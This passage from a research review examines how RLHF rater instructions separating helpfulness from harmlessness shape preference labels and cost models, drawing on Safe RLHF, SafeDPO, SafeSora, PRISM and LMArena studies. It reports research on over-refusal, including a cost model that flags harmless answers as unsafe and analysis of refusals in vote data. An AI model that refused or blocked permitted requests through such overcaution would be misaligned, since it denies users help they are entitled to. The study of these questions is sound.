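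| Starting model | Helpfulness, overall labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, overall labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Training on separate labels gave better results in every row, by an average of about five points for helpfulness and four for harmlessness. But Ji and colleagues used ordinary RLHF with the overall labels and Safe RLHF with the separate ones, so the training method differed as well as the labelling question.

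Their guidelines show how safety can enter a helpfulness judgement even when the designer wants to keep it out. Raters should put accuracy first, then consider how informative the answer is and how closely it follows the request. Safety is meant to be independent of these criteria. In one example, which compares two sets of instructions for stealing corporate secrets, the more concise set is considered more helpful.

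Another example concerns how to capture a Florida panther, an endangered animal. One answer describes tranquillisers, and the other explains the legal consequences and suggests supporting conservation. According to the guidelines, the second answer is correct because it gets the facts about the panther right. A rater who learned from this example would count changing the subject to something lawful as better task performance.

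One example from the dataset is harder to interpret. A user whose company faces a government lawsuit wants to settle it quietly and asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The rater preferred the answer that warned against bribery and recommended a lawyer, for both harmlessness and helpfulness. Disapproval of bribery may have influenced the helpfulness rating. But that answer may also be more useful to someone who wants to settle a lawsuit, just as a rater can reject a crashed car solely because it didn't reach its destination.

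The order of the questions could also affect the ratings. When raters compare two answers for helpfulness, the answers already have safety labels and comments from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that assists with the labelling. These may remind raters of the danger or reassure them that the safety labels already account for it. GPT-4's comments could also raise agreement between raters simply by giving them the same suggestions.

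### What conflicting labels can show

In *SafeSora*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 51,691 pairs of videos generated from written prompts. Raters compared the videos in each pair on instruction following, correctness, informativeness and aesthetics before choosing the more helpful one. They checked both videos for 12 kinds of harm before choosing the safer one. Among prompts that could lead to harmful videos, 53.39% of the helpfulness choices contradicted the harmlessness choices.

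Two unrelated choices would conflict half the time, so this rate corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.07. The rate does rule out that raters formed one general impression and used it to answer both questions, since the choices would then almost never conflict.

The observed 53% conflict rate does not show that raters kept safety out of their helpfulness choices, because nobody knows how often the more helpful video is also the more harmful one. If this is true of 53% of pairs, raters who followed the instruction perfectly would produce the observed rate. But if it is true of 70% of pairs and safety decides 24% of the helpfulness choices, the choices would still conflict in 0.70 × 0.76 = 53% of pairs. Careless answers would also bring the rate closer to 50%.

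Safety can affect the helpfulness choice through the aesthetics criterion. Under the SafeSora guidelines, a good video shouldn't show "disgusting" or horrible images, but some users ask for them. For a prompt requesting bloody astronaut corpses floating in space, the rater preferred one video on aesthetics and harmlessness but the other on instruction following, correctness and informativeness. The rater also chose the second video as more helpful overall. This may be typical, since instruction following had a correlation of 0.85 with overall helpfulness across the dataset. But if two videos differed less in instruction following, the rater could choose the one with better aesthetics as more helpful overall.

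SafeSora has no labels that combine helpfulness with harmlessness, so it can't show whether asking separate questions changed anything.

### Ranking two harmless answers

A harmlessness comparison is hard to answer when neither option is harmful. In SafeSora, one pair of videos shows an animal in greenery. The rater marked both as safe but still had to say which was safer, and chose the one that had lost on helpfulness. When two options have the same safety cost, the choice must depend on noise or on some quality other than safety. If that quality is helpfulness, the learned cost partly reflects task performance, with the risks described earlier.

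Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that such comparisons can make a cost model treat safe answers as unsafe, because the model has to give the slightly less harmless answer a higher cost. K answers produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels as K grows.

In their worked example, a very safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and raters consistently judge a second safe answer to be more harmful. With N comparisons and K label terms, the loss for the second answer's cost C is

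−N log σ(C + 0.9) − K log σ(−C)

Setting the derivative to zero gives N/K = σ(C)(1 + e^(C + 0.9)). At C = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 2, so roughly two comparisons per label are enough to push C above zero, into the unsafe region. Five answers produce ten comparisons, or two per label.

But the example doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues used. Their loss includes a label term for each of the two answers in every comparison, so adding comparisons also adds label terms. With N = K, the best cost for the second answer is −0.45, which is still safe. More generally, if every answer has its own cost and the rankings never rate a safe answer as more harmful than an unsafe one, no safe answer can end up with a positive cost. If any did, then in each comparison involving the safe answer with the highest cost, the label term would push that cost down harder than the ranking term could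 push it up.

Real cost models can still make such mistakes, because a neural network doesn't choose the cost of each answer independently. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe rating to a harmless reply that mentioned lockpicks to a novelist. It classified only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot as safe. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model classified 786 as safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of these. The Safe RLHF cost model therefore does seem too cautious, though the worked example doesn't explain why.

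Their cost model learns only from safety labels (2,500 in all), so nobody has to rank two harmless answers. But the labels don't distinguish mild harm from severe harm, and they may be a weaker training signal in some settings. When Dai and colleagues had used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than it did with their combined model.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, do without a cost model. They take helpfulness comparisons and safety labels, and adjust the comparisons before fitting the policy directly to them:

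- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is left out.

When one answer is safe and the other isn't, SafeDPO therefore always ranks the safe one higher, whatever the rater said about helpfulness. Any residual safety weight in the helpfulness comparisons can affect the policy only through pairs of safe answers, where raters have little danger to ignore, so SafeDPO depends much less on the helpfulness instruction than Safe RLHF does. However, it applies the veto described earlier, and a wrong safety label can reverse a comparison.

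In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) still train the cost model on harmlessness comparisons alone, without labels. They then test the finished policy on separate prompts and release it only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is low enough. This protects against an unlucky sample of prompts. But without labels to fix a zero point, it is unclear what level of real harm the cost threshold represents. The guarantee also applies to the learned cost, which includes any influence that helpfulness had on the harmlessness comparisons.

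### Whether to tell raters what to disregard

All of these designs assume that the designer is entitled to decide what raters leave out. Coyne argues that whether that is so depends on why raters' judgements should count, and distinguishes three roles. Raters can be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they can be a representative group with the authority to decide how the system should behave.

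| Role | Suitable raters | Question in the spirit of the role | Is disagreement a warning sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know its views | Would most people find this offensive? | No |
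| Authority | A random, representative sample | How would you weigh helpfulness against harm? | No |

If raters are an extension of the designers, an instruction to disregard safety needs no special defence. It is part of the job, and the designers can correct anyone who doesn't follow it. Coyne's main example of this role is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and favoured labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Safe RLHF's answer keys also fit this role.

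If raters provide evidence, the instruction asks them to report on one matter at a time. This is reasonable if people can do it accurately, which is an empirical question. Coyne says Bai and colleagues treated raters as sources of evidence, because they mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't screen them for agreement.

The instruction to judge only the task is hardest to defend if raters have authority. A representative group should decide how much danger to accept for how much help, but a task-only question leaves that decision to the person who sets the cost budget. In Safe RLHF, for instance, the researchers required an average cost of at most 0 in the first round of training and at most −3 in the later rounds.

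The drop in agreement from 69.00% to 61.65% is a loss of quality if the raters' job was to reproduce the researchers' judgement. But if the raters were representing the public, the lower figure may reflect real disagreement about how much safety should count, and a designer who removes that disagreement by changing the question loses information.

Coyne recommends dividing the labelling into separate qualities and choosing the appropriate role for each. This supports asking separate questions about helpfulness and harm, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the answers, and Coyne acknowledges that this decision raises the problem of roles again. As the voting examples showed, the score learned from a mixed pool doesn't reliably represent the raters' average view, which weakens the possible argument that overall comparisons are more democratic because raters do the weighing themselves.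 It might be better to have trained raters answer the narrow questions and a representative group make overall comparisons on a smaller sample. The designer could then estimate the public's safety weights from the group's answers and use that estimate in setting the budget.

Raters need to know whether safety counts, whichever role the designer chooses. InstructGPT's labellers had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they couldn't tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Raters will resolve such an ambiguity differently, which Coyne suggests may partly explain why agreement is often low. Similarly, if a designer asked only which answer is "more helpful", some raters would count a refusal to explain bribery as helpful and others wouldn't, so the labels would reflect a mixture of safety weights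 even though the designer hadn't asked about safety.

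## What raters' choices and stated reasons show in large preference datasets

Researchers can also use existing comparisons to look for how much weight raters give to safety. Some chatbot datasets record raters' reasons along with their choices, and others are large enough to show which kinds of answer tend to win. These datasets can show which criteria raters seem to use, but not what a different instruction would change, because nobody varied the instruction within them.

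### What raters say about their choices

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to rate how important various chatbot qualities, including safety, were to them before letting them talk to 21 language models. In each conversation, participants scored up to four answers to their opening message, without guidelines on what makes an answer good. Afterwards they rated how well their favourite had done on each quality and how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

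For every quality except safety, people's ratings of their favourite's performance correlated strongly with their ratings of how much that quality had mattered. Both ratings correlated only weakly with what the same people had said they valued in general. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation topic, the models or the task design may explain the weak correlations.

Safety may be the exception because, when all four answers are harmless, a person can truthfully say that the winner was very safe and that safety didn't affect the choice. Pairs with equal safety cost provide no information about λ, so a low rating for safety as a reason doesn't imply a low safety weight. The strong correlations for other qualities are also ambiguous, because someone who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything and then cite everything as a reason.

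In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better one and explained why in their own words. Their guidelines put following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. A language model classified the explanations, and 90.1% mentioned something close to the five scored qualities, such as relevance or good writing. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% mentioned agreeing with the user or imitating the user's writing. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance.

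The raters' stated reasons are weak evidence of what decided their choices. The raters had just scored both answers on those five qualities and had seen sample explanations, so they knew which reasons were acceptable. They could also have been sincerely mistaken, like Nisbett and Wilson's students, who denied an influence that the experiment had demonstrated. The raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues say that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer people read last may have made a stronger impression. If reading order did affect the choices, raters are unlikely to have given it as a reason.

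The results also depend on how the explanations are classified. Helpfulness appeared in 11.0% of explanations when the researchers counted keywords, but in 77.5% when the language model judged them. The researchers didn't check whether explanations mentioned safety, so these figures can't show how often raters rejected an answer as dangerous.

### Criteria inferred from the choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, inferred criteria without asking raters for reasons. Their method has three steps:

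1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the difference between two answers as a combination of 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "refuses user's request".
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

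The last step resembles the regression for λ, except that nobody knows the true task reward or safety cost of an answer. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table shows results for features related to safety or refusal. LMArena is a public website where visitors compare chatbots and vote. The Anthropic data are the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons described earlier.

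| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |

Refusing affected votes on LMArena more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, while the winning answers were often unsafe. A reward model trained on the votes chose the safe answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the votes in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusals raised this to 46.2% without harming the model's other abilities. Designers can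 therefore correct some unwanted criteria after the votes are collected, if they know which pairs to change.

In such a conflict pair, voters who care about safety will still choose the full answer over the refusal if they value the help more than they mind the harm, so the votes don't show that the public gives safety no weight. On average, any weight these voters gave safety was too small to make up for the lost help. Some of them evidently wanted the unsafe content itself, since answers that avoided sexual content also lost votes in pairs without an explicit refusal.

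The pattern is reversed in the Anthropic data, where answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost. Many of those raters had instructions to judge harmlessness, whereas LMArena's voters choose whichever answer they prefer. The reversal is what we would expect if instructions affect choices, but the people and the prompts also differed, so the instructions may not be the cause.

A feature can also predict choices without causing them. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what users had asked. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

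Some Community Alignment raters also explained their choices, so the two kinds of evidence could be checked against each other. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Stated reasons therefore carry some information about the raters' criteria, but many explanations matched none of the active features that the method had found.

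### Choices that go against written principles

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses 21 written principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair, if either, followed each principle better, and the researchers compared these judgments with the raters' choices.

In the harmlessness part of the Anthropic data, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which fits a task about avoiding harm. But the raters as a group didn't treat any principle as absolute, since none prevailed every time it conflicted with another.

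The more useful results come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has overall, helpfulness and safety labels for the same pairs of responses. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by the priority they received under each kind of label. The overall ranking ordered 25.6% of pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking, and 32.1% differently from the safety ranking. They conclude that raters put helpfulness first when judging overall quality. This may be right, but each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

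They also measured how often raters chose against the principles when every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one.

| Labels | Choices against unanimous principles |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness part | 28.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, overall | 14.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | 14.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 20.0% |

Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes them as raters misreading or ignoring the text of the principles. Some may be GPT-4o's mistakes rather than the raters', since GPT-4o alone judged what the principles required.

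Another possibility for the helpfulness labels is that the raters were following their instructions. If two answers are equally helpful but one is crueller, the principles about harm unanimously favour the kinder answer, but a rater told to ignore harm has no reason to choose it. The rise from 14.4% to 20.0% is too large to be chance. It could mean that the helpfulness instruction lowered the weight raters gave to safety, or that they answered the helpfulness question less carefully. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by looking separately at pairs in which only the principle of being helpful favours an answer. Carelessness would increase choices against that principle too, but a lower safety weight would not.

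### Judgements that change when people repeat them

All of these analyses assume that raters have a judgement to discover. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't reflect a settled preference. Some raters have no opinion but answer because the task requires it, while others form a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

The researchers found PRISM participants who had scored exactly the same answer to the same message more than once. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 to participants having no real opinion and 14 to judgements made on the spot. They assigned these categories themselves, largely from the content, so the split is an interpretation.

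Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful prompts are. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. When two ratings were of equivalent prompts, they differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters raised the average rating and flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Averaging over more raters wouldn't correct this kind of bias. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, though, because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing highly inconsistent raters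 would produce a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among raters who passed attention checks and depended on the wording and content of the prompts. A more serious limitation for this report is that the data are ratings of single items rather than comparisons. Someone whose use of the scale drifts from day to day could score an answer 50 and later 100, but still prefer it to the same alternative every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task, and that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

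If no stable judgement exists, it isn't obvious what an instruction can steer. The answer depends on why the judgement is unstable. Take two raters who compare Fast with Slow many times. One thinks only of progress half the time (λ = 0) and worries about danger the other half (λ = 2). The other has no view and picks at random. With β = 1 for the first rater, the results are:

| Rater | Chooses Fast, no instruction | Chooses Fast, effective task-only instruction |
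|---|---|---|
| Alternates between two concerns | 48% | 95% |
| Has no view | 50% | 50% |

The two raters make almost the same choices until the question changes. An instruction can determine which concern the first rater attends to, perhaps more easily than it could change a firm conviction, but it can't elicit information from the second rater.

If an instruction can shift a rater's judgement, other influences may shift it too, such as the wording of the question or the order of the clips. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters in the same direction, but it proposes a test of this and reports no data. The residual safety weight measured in a short pilot may therefore not hold for a different wording or a long labelling project. Repeating a few pairs under each instruction would show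 how much the answers vary when the question stays the same.

### Raters who want to shape the system

Some raters may have a clear judgement and still not report it, because they care what the system will learn. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this kind of behaviour with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject unfair offers, although a player who cared only about the money would accept any offer.

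In the first experiment of *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) analysed the choices of 213 people who received offers of $1 to $6 from an AI system or another person. The researchers told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did (p = 0.01), which reduced their own earnings.

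They could have been training the AI to make them better offers later. A second experiment therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group. Rejecting an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents, so the sacrifice was small.

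Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the same shift across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers more often when they later played again, even after learning that their choices would no longer train one.

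These results make it more plausible that raters who expect their answers to train a car would penalise danger even when told to judge only task performance. This is an inference, because the participants made choices about money and fairness, and nobody told them to ignore fairness. Raters might be less willing to influence training this way than the participants were, because their job is to follow instructions and they may lose work if they fail quality checks. But preventing collisions could matter far more to them than a fair split of a few dollars.

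A strategic rater, unlike someone under the halo effect, knows which car did the task better and chooses the other one. Practice with feedback might therefore reduce the halo effect without changing strategic answers.

Researchers could measure the strategic part by giving all raters the same task-only instruction and conflict pairs, but telling only half of them that their answers will train a car. To keep this honest, they would leave the other half's answers out of the training data. If habits carry over as they did in the ultimatum game, raters who start with overall comparisons may keep penalising danger in the task-only ones. A study that asks the same raters for both kinds of comparison should therefore randomise which comes first.
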